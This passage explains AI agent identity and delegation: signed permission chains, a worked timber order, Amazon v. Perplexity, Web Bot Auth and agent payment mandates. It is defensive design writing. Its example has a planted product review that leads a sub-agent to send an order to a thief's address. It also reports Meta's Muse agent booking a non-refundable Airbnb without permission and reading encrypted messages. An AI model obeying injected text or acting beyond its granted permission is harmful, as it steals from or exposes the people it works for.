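Tobin South and colleagues had worked out a way to keep the person and the agent apart in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Alan Chan, who developed the idea of agent IDs, is among the co-authors. Their design extends OAuth, the login token system that the telephone company used in the scam example, and OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that informs a service who has logged in. It has three tokens:

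1. A user token identifies the person, as it does today when someone logs in to one website with an account from another.
2. An agent token identifies the agent and describes its properties.
3. A delegation token connects the two, and sets out what the person allows the agent to do and for how long.

Because the tokens are separate, a service can accept the office manager but refuse her agent, or let the agent read invoices but not pay them. The manager can also cancel the delegation token without affecting her own login.

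People usually describe what they want in ordinary language, which software can't enforce reliably. South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into precise access rules that a person can inspect. For example, "get the oak for spring, but nothing too dear" might become a rule that allows only oak, at up to 90 dollars a board. If the translation leaves out a condition, every later check will enforce the wrong rule.

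South was also the first author of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation, the industry group behind OpenID Connect, published in October 2025. The paper lists measures that companies can take immediately and problems that remain unsolved, including how trust should pass along a chain of agents and how people can supervise agents that act very quickly. Biometric Update's *With the US all in on AI* reported that an agent may also alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. Under Thakker's rule, such an agent's requests would only sometimes carry a person's identity.

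In its March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of agent identity systems and what companies have implemented. Delegation from one agent to another is a good example, since it is simple in principle but has complicated details.

### A delegation chain, step by step

Suppose the joinery lets its purchasing agent spend up to 10,000 dollars on timber within one hour. The agent starts a sub-agent to buy some of the oak and limits it to 2,000 dollars and one supplier, Northfield Timber. Each permission is a short signed document that contains the public key of the agent that receives it.

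| | First permission | Second permission | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed by | Joinery | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent |
| Given to | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent | Northfield |
| Goods | Timber | Oak | 40 oak boards |
| Amount | Up to 10,000 dollars | Up to 2,000 dollars | 1,850 dollars |
| Supplier | Any | Northfield | Northfield |
| Time | 9:00 to 10:00 | 9:10 to 9:40 | 9:20 |

The sub-agent sends Northfield the order and both permissions. Northfield's software then makes five checks:

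1. It takes the joinery's public key from a credential whose issuer it trusts, and uses it to check the signature on the first permission. That permission contains the purchasing agent's public key.
2. It uses the purchasing agent's key to check the second permission, which contains the sub-agent's key, and the sub-agent's key to check the order.
3. It compares the two permissions line by line. Oak is timber, 2,000 is less than 10,000, Northfield is one of the possible suppliers, and the half-hour falls within the hour.
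4. It compares the order with the second permission in the same way.
5. It looks up whether anybody has revoked one of the keys or permissions.

If *A*₁ is the set of orders that the first permission allows and *A*₂ the set that the second allows, Northfield requires that *A*₂ lie inside *A*₁ and that the order belong to *A*₂. Authority therefore can't grow as it passes down the chain. If the sub-agent changes its limit to 20,000 dollars, the purchasing agent's signature no longer matches. If the purchasing agent signs a limit of 12,000 dollars, the signature is valid but the third check fails. A thief who copies both permissions can't sign an order without the sub-agent's private key.

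Revoking a permission also invalidates any permission derived from it. If the joinery cancels the first permission at 9:15, the order at 9:20 fails, even though nobody has cancelled the second. If Northfield can't reach the list of revoked permissions, it must either reject the order or risk accepting one that is no longer authorized. The short time limit limits that risk, since the sub-agent's permission ends at 9:40 regardless.

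These checks don't enforce the joinery's overall budget. The purchasing agent could sign permissions for six sub-agents to spend 2,000 dollars each, all at different suppliers. Every supplier would find a valid chain, and the joinery would owe up to 12,000 dollars. Northfield can add up the orders it receives, but it can't see those placed elsewhere. Enforcing the budget requires a running total across suppliers, which could be kept by the joinery's own server or, in the payment schemes, by a bank or card network.

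The chain also reveals the customer's spending limit to Northfield while they are still negotiating the price, because Northfield has to see both numbers to confirm that 2,000 is less than 10,000. The joinery could have its own server check the chain and answer only yes or no. Northfield would then have to trust the server's answer, and it couldn't accept orders while the server was down.

### An order that passes every check

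Before placing the order, the sub-agent reads Northfield's product page, including the customer reviews. A thief has posted a review with a notice to purchasing agents that all joinery orders this week should be delivered to a yard at 14 Dock Road. The sub-agent treats this as an instruction and orders forty boards for delivery there.

All five checks pass because the sub-agent did sign the order, for the right goods and within its limits, and nobody has revoked anything. Northfield is honest and ships the oak, and the thief collects it on Thursday.

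The joinery could prevent this theft by adding its own address to the first permission. OAuth has an extension for such detailed limits, Rich Authorization Requests. But the permission also leaves out the boards' moisture content, so a dishonest supplier could use a similar trick to sell the agent oak that is too damp for furniture. The joinery can specify only the limits it thinks of, and if it specifies everything, it has more or less placed the order itself and has little need of an agent. A commenter on NIST's August post similarly objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

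A more general defence would track where each part of an order came from. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues included this among its areas of interest, under data flows. A rule could then allow delivery addresses only from the joinery's own records, which would stop the theft even if nobody had thought of Dock Road or of reviews. The agent would still need some outside information, such as the price on the supplier's page.

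### The confused deputy

The sub-agent in this example is a confused deputy, like the purchasing agent that ordered walnut at its freight sub-agent's request. Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file where it should save their debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in that folder. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the company's bills, although the customer had no right to touch the file.

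The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Thakker's rule would have prevented this. The customer wasn't allowed to write to the billing file, so the compiler couldn't have done so on the customer's behalf. The rule also stops employees from using an agent to get round their own limits. If an apprentice who isn't allowed to buy anything asks the purchasing agent for walnut, the request fails because it carries his identity.

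The rule doesn't help with the Dock Road order because the thief never makes a request in his own name. His text reaches the sub-agent while it is working for the joinery, so the order carries only the names of parties allowed to buy oak. A traditional program has separate, fixed places for file names and commands, but a language model receives its instructions and the supplier's reviews as one stream of text and has to infer which sentences to follow.

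Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions. In the theft, these measures usefully cap the loss at 2,000 dollars and protect the joinery's other accounts, but they do not stop the attack.

Some security measures add a new deputy, a program that acts with authority on an agent's behalf. For example, companies often place a program called a proxy between an agent and outside services. The proxy adds the password to each request, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. But Thakker warns in Help Net Security that a proxy that adds the password to every request will also add it to requests from a hijacked agent. If all agents share one password behind the proxy, they also look identical in the log. He recommends giving the proxy a list of permitted destinations and each agent a separate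 identity.

### Why asking a person wears off

The office manager would probably have noticed the address in Dock Road if the sub-agent had sent her the order for approval. But requiring approval would create a lot of requests. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, said at the conference where Galluzzo spoke that some people now have over a hundred agents.

People soon stop reading such requests, as Reid and colleagues described. NIST compares the effect to a known attack in which a thief who has somebody's password triggers repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often unintentionally trains its user to do the same. NIST also notes that approvals are meant partly to establish who is responsible, and an approval that nobody read is weak evidence of that. In the Dock Road case, the log would record that the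 manager had personally approved the theft, which might leave her worse off than if the agent had never asked.

An agent's requests to its user can also be dangerous. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect models to tools, allows an agent to be sent back to its user for more information. If the agent asks for a password, a user who answers is sharing logins again. MCP's rules include a warning against using this feature to request sensitive information.

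The manager could instead approve a whole plan in advance, such as "forty boards from Northfield, delivered to our workshop". NIST calls this a flight plan. The software would interrupt her only if the agent departed from it, so she would see one request about Dock Road instead of a hundred routine ones. This seems more promising than a prompt at every step, though it depends on software that can recognise a departure.

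Forrest's company offers a different remedy, free software that asks for a live image of the user's face before an important action. An agent that knows its user's password can't easily fake this, so the check is good evidence that a person was present. It doesn't show that the person read the request, so users can still approve actions without reading what they're approving.

### Which parts are standards

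Many technical documents on agent identity look alike but differ greatly in standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the relevant internet standards, accepts drafts from anyone. A few drafts gain a working group's support, and some of those become published standards after long review.

| Building block | Purpose | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets software act for a user | Published IETF standard; the concept paper lists version 2.1 as a draft |
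| Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP | Set detailed limits; tie a token to a key | Published IETF standards |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Published IETF standard |
| OpenID Connect | Informs a service who logged in | Finished specification of the OpenID Foundation |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Open framework from outside the IETF |
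| WIMSE | Identifies programs across several systems | IETF working group; "emerging" according to NIST in August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry a request's authority along a chain of programs | Under development in an IETF working group |
| Agent Identity Framework | Divides agent trust into five layers | Individual draft with no official standing |

The last row refers to *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI submitted to the IETF in April and that expires on 6 October 2026. No working group had adopted it. In its standard notice on the draft, the IETF warns readers to cite such documents only as work in progress. A company that advertises compliance with such a draft is complying with one author's proposal.

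Sharif points out that OAuth identifies a registered application, while several agents may run inside that application and make decisions nobody listed in advance. If one of them misbehaves, cancelling the application's access stops them all. He compares identifying only the application to authenticating a container without checking what is inside. He proposes that each agent have its own credential and sign every operation, with a timestamp and a single-use number. He would build this on top of OAuth, so on the question that divided NIST's respondents he is closer to the larger camp than his criticism suggests.

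Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. The draft recommends a security add-on for MCP that supplies these features, so Sharif was counting the servers that lack what the draft proposes. Even if the true figure is much lower, most tools that agents use can't yet take part in a chain like the joinery's.

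### What is voluntary and what binds

Neither the joinery nor Northfield has to follow the tenets. NIST's practice guides have no legal force either, although a large customer could write the guides' requirements into its contracts. Existing law still applies to what AI agents do, including the law on delegation that courts developed for human representatives such as estate agents.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a newer US document, which is also voluntary. It sets out ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, mainly for organisations that train or test them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to give agents minimal access, route their traffic through a monitored gateway, and prepare ways to shut them down quickly. They also advise developers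 to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security settings.

The playbook defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if an attacker planted the instruction, the action counts as instructed, so the Dock Road order would not be a control incident. The distinction makes sense for developers, who need to know whether the agent itself went wrong, but an investigator can't apply it without knowing what the agent had read. If a log recorded only the order, the signatures and the permissions, the agent would appear to have carried out the theft without being instructed to.

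In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. He has a commercial interest, but the playbook is indeed mainly for the organisation running the agent, which can read the agent's instructions and shut it down. A company receiving the agent's requests may see only unusual requests made with a valid token, and needs to find out quickly whom to call.

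Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, nine months before the playbook, although the National Law Review calls the playbook the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. Like the tenets, the framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and only the access it needs. It covers management in more depth than NIST does, including who in a company answers for an agent, which decisions need a person's approval, and whether approvers are still paying attention after some months. It is also voluntary, though it notes that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

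The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Sharif argues that current logs undermine these duties because they don't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. Sharif may be right about good practice, but Article 12 contains no general requirement for agent IDs or delegation chains. It requires logs to identify individuals only for remote biometric identification, where they must show who verified a match.

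The logging duties are also some way off. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules that month, to December 2027 for systems like those that screen job applicants and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only buys timber belongs to neither group, so Article 12 will not require the joinery to keep a log even then.

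## Websites that refuse AI agents: Amazon v. Perplexity and after

NIST wrote its tenets for companies that want others to recognise their agents. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, chose not to identify its agent to Amazon. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can use a customer's Amazon account to find and order products. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, without labelling the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to National Law Review.

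### Amazon's lawsuit

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It accused the company of covertly entering customers' private accounts. According to The Indian Express, Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried about its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

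In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. She found that Perplexity had probably broken both laws by entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the customers had given theirs. Perplexity appealed. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the order never took effect because it was put on hold during the appeal.

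The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case turned on finding the proper analogy, according to a wire report on Stockopedia. In the end, the judges looked closely at which computer contacts Amazon when the Assistant shops:

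1. The customer asks the Assistant to find, say, a desk lamp.
2. The browser on her own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back, such as to click on the third lamp.
5. The customer's browser follows the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon.

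Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the customer's computer, never with Perplexity's. The judges took this description largely from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

On 4 August 2026, the court vacated the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed a computer. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the customer had entered Amazon's. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

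Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook. But as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the judges in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers, and had focused on whether it had permission. The court in Amazon's case also worried that if Perplexity was breaking the CFAA, which is mainly a criminal law, prosecutors might accuse ordinary customers of helping.

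Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit has returned to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its case with more evidence.

### Who answers for what the Assistant does

The ruling attributes the Assistant's visits to its user only for the purposes of the two anti-hacking laws. If the Assistant orders ten lamps instead of one, a court could still hold Perplexity responsible under other law. The judges expressly left such claims open, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). EFF reports that they also noted there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

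Who counts as accessing Amazon's site depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's computer to its own servers, the customer would notice little difference, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's. National Law Review lists this among the facts that could lead to a different result, along with an agent that acts without a specific instruction and a provider that controls the customer's login.

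Those conditions may apply to Muse, the consumer agent that Meta launched on 8 September. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one) and keeps customers' passwords in secure storage. If the virtual machine is on Meta's servers, as seems likely, Meta is much closer to "entering" Amazon than Perplexity was.

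The ruling also doesn't help Amazon find out what happened in a particular purchase. As with any borrowed login, Amazon's records would look the same whether the customer or the Assistant had ordered the ten lamps. The screenshots and instructions that passed through Perplexity's servers would be far more useful, but only if Perplexity kept them and someone could make it hand them over.

The judges ruled only on the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still regulate agents through its terms of service. It could sue for breach of contract or block agents it doesn't want, but it has to recognise agents to enforce a rule against them.

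### From a label to a signature

Software traditionally identifies itself with the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to give its name and version. Perplexity could have used this line to reveal when a customer had turned on the Assistant. But the sender can write anything there, so a thief's program can claim to be a well-known company's agent, and an agent can claim to be an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent sometimes has an innocent reason to name the browser it uses, because websites may not display properly otherwise.

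Sites can also check the IP address a request comes from. This is awkward when agents run on rented machines, because the address belongs to the cloud company and may have a history from earlier tenants. A third option is a password agreed between each agent's provider and each website, but this would require thousands of agreements.

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to replace these labels with digital signatures. Thibault Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told the IETF's web engineers about the first two drafts in Meunier (2025), and now develops the protocol with Sandor Major of Google. Suppose a company called Planer supplies the joinery's purchasing agent, and the agent wants to see Northfield Timber's price list:

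1. Planer creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software prepares a short text containing Northfield's domain name, the address of Planer's website, the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends its request with three extra lines, which contain Planer's address, a description of what the signature covers, and the signature.
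4. Northfield's server downloads the list of keys from Planer's website, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the key with the matching identifier.
5. The server reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. If both are valid, Northfield applies its policy for Planer's agents. It might show them the prices, limit them to ten requests a minute, or turn them away.

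An impostor can put Planer's address in his request, but he can't produce a signature that matches a key on Planer's website. If he signs with his own key and gives his own address, Northfield will see that address instead. Planer doesn't need approval from a central registrar or a prior agreement with Northfield.

The signature in this example identifies Planer but not the joinery. It is much less specific than the agent IDs that Chan and his co-authors proposed, each of which belongs to one running agent. Planer could publish a separate key for each agent, but Meunier and Major warn that websites could use a key tied to one person to track them.

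The protocol also leaves out authorisation and delegation, which the joinery's chain of permissions provided. The basic signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of an order, so anyone who captured it could use it for other requests to the same site until it expired. Agents can choose to sign more of the request, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. If someone steals Planer's key, Planer can remove it from the list, but a website that refreshes its copy once a day may accept the stolen key until its next refresh.

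Web Bot Auth would not have revealed the Assistant to Amazon either. Perplexity already had a simple way to announce its agent and chose not to use it, so it presumably would not have used a better one. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. They stress that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is a human, a machine or someone trying to hide.

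Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard, but it is further along than Sharif's draft because an IETF working group has adopted it. The current version, which the group published on 1 September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group was supposed to submit a finished specification by 30 April, so it is well behind schedule. Some companies already send signed requests based on earlier versions. A companion draft submitted to the IETF, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a file in which an agent's provider can describe the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. One of that draft's authors works for Amazon, according to the same blog post.

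### Four companies, four policies

Large companies reached very different decisions about customers' agents in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | Policy | What the customer's agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Blocked Muse on 20 September | Muse can't shop there while the block lasts |
| Walmart | Opened a gateway to Muse on 24 November, by invitation | Buy within limits that the customer sets |
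| United | Barred unauthorised third-party agents on 11 November | Research flights, but a person must complete checkout and check-in |
| Delta | Accepts agents that use customers' authenticated accounts | Book, while the customer remains responsible |

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon had blocked Muse less than two weeks after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Muse users now saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, which was one of the options the Ninth Circuit had left open. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature or an honest label,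 perhaps from its network addresses or its behaviour. This would probably be harder with an agent like the Assistant, which runs on customers' own computers.

Walmart gives each agent a separate profile within the customer's account. The customer can require the agent to ask before every purchase, or let it spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Her order history shows which purchases the agent made, and she can delete the profile whenever she wants. The agent never receives her card number. This arrangement is close to what NIST recommends, and it resolves the question that Amazon couldn't answer about the lamps. Agents that use Walmart's ordinary website instead of the gateway need a person's approval for every purchase, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026).

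United blocks agents on its own website and also bans browser extensions and agents that book through travel agencies. Its contract now allows it to cancel bookings that agents manage. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that United can permit particular agents, but had no such agreements when it announced the policy.

Delta holds the customer responsible. This rule is simple, but as with any shared login, it can be unclear who used the account. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, whose household AI assistant redeems 120,000 of her frequent-flyer miles without her permission. If a thief had hijacked the account, a rule like Delta's could leave Sarah to bear the loss.

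### Security or competition

Once an agent identifies itself, a website can refuse it for any reason, including that it belongs to a competitor. This is the strongest objection to making identification mandatory. Amazon sells its own AI shopping assistant, and its advertising business brings in 68.6 billion dollars, nearly a tenth of its annual revenue. An agent that goes straight to the product could reduce that advertising revenue. According to a *Fortune* report summarised in Infobae's *Amazon y Meta negocian levantar el bloqueo a Muse* (2026), Amazon and Meta were negotiating in late November about letting Muse back in, and mainly discussed search results and advertising. This suggests that security was not the only problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wants a "fair exchange of value".

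United's motives are also mixed. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the day before the ban that he didn't want to create "another middleman", as Engadget reports. Airlines already pay commissions to many companies that sell their tickets, and Meta plans to charge a small commission on purchases through Muse.

Still, websites have some real security concerns. Biometric Update recounts reports that Meta employees testing Muse saw it book a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, read encrypted messages, and display what appeared to be other users' bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. If customers share their passwords with such an agent, an airline can expect complaints about missing miles and will have to investigate them with poor evidence.

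But most of these concerns justify something narrower than a ban. United has a good reason to require passengers to make the explosives declaration themselves at check-in, but that is no reason to stop an agent from buying the ticket three months earlier. Walmart deals with unintended purchases through spending limits and separate profiles, without excluding Muse. A ban is easier to introduce and may make sense until an airline has built similar controls, but United could set out what an agent would have to do to be allowed to use its site.

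A website that admits an agent can still control much of what the agent is shown. When Muse receives a shopping list, it passes the list to Walmart, which chooses the products to offer. A Walmart executive said in March that Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, selects and ranks the items shown to other companies' agents that contact it. He also said that advertisers pay Walmart for the resulting sales. According to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Walmart hasn't disclosed whether paid placements affect what Muse receives.

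The order could matter a lot. In a test that Search Engine Journal describes, nine AI models shopped from lists that each included an obvious fake deal. They bought the fake 65 per cent of the time when it was at the top and 34 per cent when it was lower down. The test didn't include Muse or human shoppers, so agents may be no worse than people in this respect. But a customer who uses Muse may never see what else Walmart offered, while a person on Walmart's website can scroll past the first few results.

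One possible compromise is to require agents to identify themselves but forbid large websites to reject them without a good reason. Websites could still block an agent that breaks into accounts or sends thousands of requests a second, but could no longer block one merely for skipping advertisements. Someone would have to decide which reasons are good enough, and Amazon would probably argue that lost advertising is a real cost of serving agents. The Ninth Circuit touched on this conflict when Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", but a court interpreting an anti-hacking law can't write general rules of access.

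### Who checks, and what they learn

Identification also gives power to whoever checks the identities. Biometric Update reports that Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, makes this argument. If every airline looked up Sarah's agent in one central list, the company that ran the list would see all her bookings. It could charge for each check, and if its servers failed, her agent would stop working everywhere. The advantage of a central list is that Sarah could shut off a hijacked agent with a single request.

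Web Bot Auth avoids a central list because each provider publishes its own keys. However, websites may leave checking signatures to a company that filters their incoming traffic, as Cloudflare does for many sites. Such a company can already see much of that traffic, and its default settings could also determine which signed agents most small websites accept, since few owners would review a list of agents.

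The keys can create a privacy problem even without a central list. If Sarah's agent uses the same key with an airline, a hotel and a pharmacy, the three can compare their records and find that they have the same customer. They don't need to know her name, and deleting her cookies won't stop them. With Web Bot Auth, Planer could avoid the problem by signing for all its customers with one shared key, so that a website couldn't tell them apart by their signatures. But then the website couldn't use the signature to work out whose agent had misbehaved.

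Credentials that can't be linked across sites can preserve some privacy and some accountability. The agent creates a separate key for each business, so an airline and a hotel identify it by different numbers. If it showed both businesses the same credential, they could still link the two keys through the credential's serial number or the issuer's signature. The agent therefore proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential from, say, a bank, without showing the credential. It can also reveal only the facts a business needs, such as that its user is over 18, without giving a date of birth. The airline can still recognise the agent on its next visit and ban it after a fraud.

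Indicio sells unlinkable connections of this kind, which is partly why it argues for them. They would work well for browsing and comparing prices, where a shop rarely needs to know who is asking. They would help much less with booking a flight and a hotel, since the airline needs the passenger's legal name and the hotel will probably ask for the same name and card number. They also don't stop a website from excluding a rival's agent if the agent has to reveal who made it.

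Unlinkable credentials also make it harder to stop an agent that causes trouble on many sites, like the one that floods websites with junk in the example from Chan and his co-authors. If the agent gives each website a different number, the site operators can't compare records to find out that their complaints are about the same agent. The deployer might keep a private record of which numbers belong together and use it only when a site operator complains. Sarah would then have to trust the deployer with the list of visits she wanted to keep from everyone else.

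## Know Your Agent in payments

A shop that admits an AI agent still has to decide whether to accept its payment, and the customer's bank has to decide whether to approve it. Banks already verify who a new customer is and then watch the account for suspicious transactions, a routine called Know Your Customer (KYC). Know Your Agent (KYA) applies the same idea to software that spends somebody's money.

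The phrase "Know Your Agent" was in print by 2025, when David Birch and Jelena Hoffart argued in the *Journal of Digital Banking* that banks would soon need an industry-wide way to verify agents and the rights their users had given them. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the codes that financial regulators use to identify companies, discusses their argument in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026).

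### What KYA asks for

Johnny Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, an article for the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting, lists four capabilities: establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do and for whom, keeping clear accountability for everything it does, and monitoring its behaviour continuously. Ayers runs Socure, an identity company, so he has an interest in more checks. He also argues that KYA fails without rigorous KYC. This seems right, because knowing which customer an agent acts for is little use if the customer opened the account with stolen identity documents.

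Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides KYA into five checks. Here they are for an agent that buys shoes:

| Check | Question | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and who stands behind it? | A shopping app, acting for a registered user |
| Capability | What can it do technically? | Search shops, fill baskets and sign orders |
| Authority | What may it do? | Buy one pair of shoes for less than 120 dollars |
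| Provenance | How did this order come about? | The user's request, the pages the agent read, the model version |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or remedy it? | The user can cancel the permission, and the shop accepts returns |

Gong stresses that being able to make a payment is different from being authorized to make it. An agent that can charge a card for shoes can technically also charge it for a television. Gong also wants checks to continue after approval, because an agent's model and tools can change.

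For this reason, GLEIF expects that a precise identity standard for agents could take a long time to develop. Until then, it may be enough to know who controls an agent and what that person or company has allowed it to do. Most of the payment schemes below take this approach, so "Know Your Agent" is a slightly misleading name for them.

### Why payments need fixed rules

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note that doesn't necessarily represent the Fund's views, divides an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent works out what the user wants, searches and compares options. In the authorisation layer, software checks the proposed payment against the user's permission, spending limits and sanctions lists. In the settlement layer, card networks and other payment systems move the money.

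Davidovic and Tourpe want to confine the agent's judgement to the intent layer and have the other two layers follow fixed rules. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, some of them invented. A wrong answer does little harm when the agent is comparing shoes, but a payment made in error may be impossible to reverse. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and a court can later check whether the software applied it. Developers can make a model less random, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this doesn't guarantee a result that others can reproduce and interpret legally.

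In practice, statistical models and fixed rules are harder to separate. Banks use statistical models to detect fraud, and Davidovic and Tourpe accept that such models may inform authorisation as long as the decision follows fixed rules. If a model gives a payment a risk score of 0.81 and the rule is to refuse anything above 0.80, the rule is predictable, but the outcome still depends on the model.

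The note suggests that regulators consider the implications of moving from KYC to KYA, under which financial bots would need verifiable identities linked to legal entities. It also recommends human approval for high-value payments, but warns that this can delay payments and leave firms short of cash.

### Buying shoes under AP2

For the authorisation layer, Davidovic and Tourpe point to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched with payment companies in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance. The current version, 0.2, uses two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits, and ends as a closed mandate for one specific purchase.

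Suppose the joinery's office manager needs safety shoes in size 43 for an apprentice. She tells her shopping agent to spend less than 120 dollars and to buy them by Friday. The example follows the process in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, with invented names and prices:

1. On Monday, the agent finds two suitable models, the Ridge and the Forge, and drafts two open mandates.
2. The manager reads the drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
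3. On Wednesday, a shop called Bootroom offers the Ridge for 109 dollars plus 7 for delivery, and its software signs the offer.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, one accepting this offer and one authorising a payment of 116 dollars.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the manager's card. The provider checks them and returns a token for this purchase only.
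6. The agent sends Bootroom the token and the checkout mandates. Bootroom checks the order, its payment processor checks the payment, and each issues a signed receipt.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open checkout | One pair, Ridge or Forge, size 43, from either of two named shops | The manager | Bootroom |
| Open payment | Up to 119.99 dollars, to either shop, by Friday | The manager | Credential provider, payment processor, sometimes the card network |
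| Closed checkout | One pair of Ridge from Bootroom | The agent | Bootroom |
| Closed payment | 116 dollars to Bootroom from the manager's card | The agent | Credential provider, payment processor, sometimes the card network |

The open mandates contain the agent's public key, as the joinery's permissions did. The closed mandates contain a hash of Bootroom's offer, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order. If the manager wants to approve the final basket herself, she signs the closed mandates and doesn't need the open ones.

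Splitting the mandates also protects the manager's bargaining position. In the joinery's chain of permissions, Northfield Timber could see the customer's spending limit. Under AP2, the limit is in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment companies. The protection is weaker if Bootroom processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

### What the limits leave out

The manager asked for shoes by Friday, but AP2's date limit applies to the payment, so the agent could pay on Friday evening for shoes that arrive the following Wednesday.

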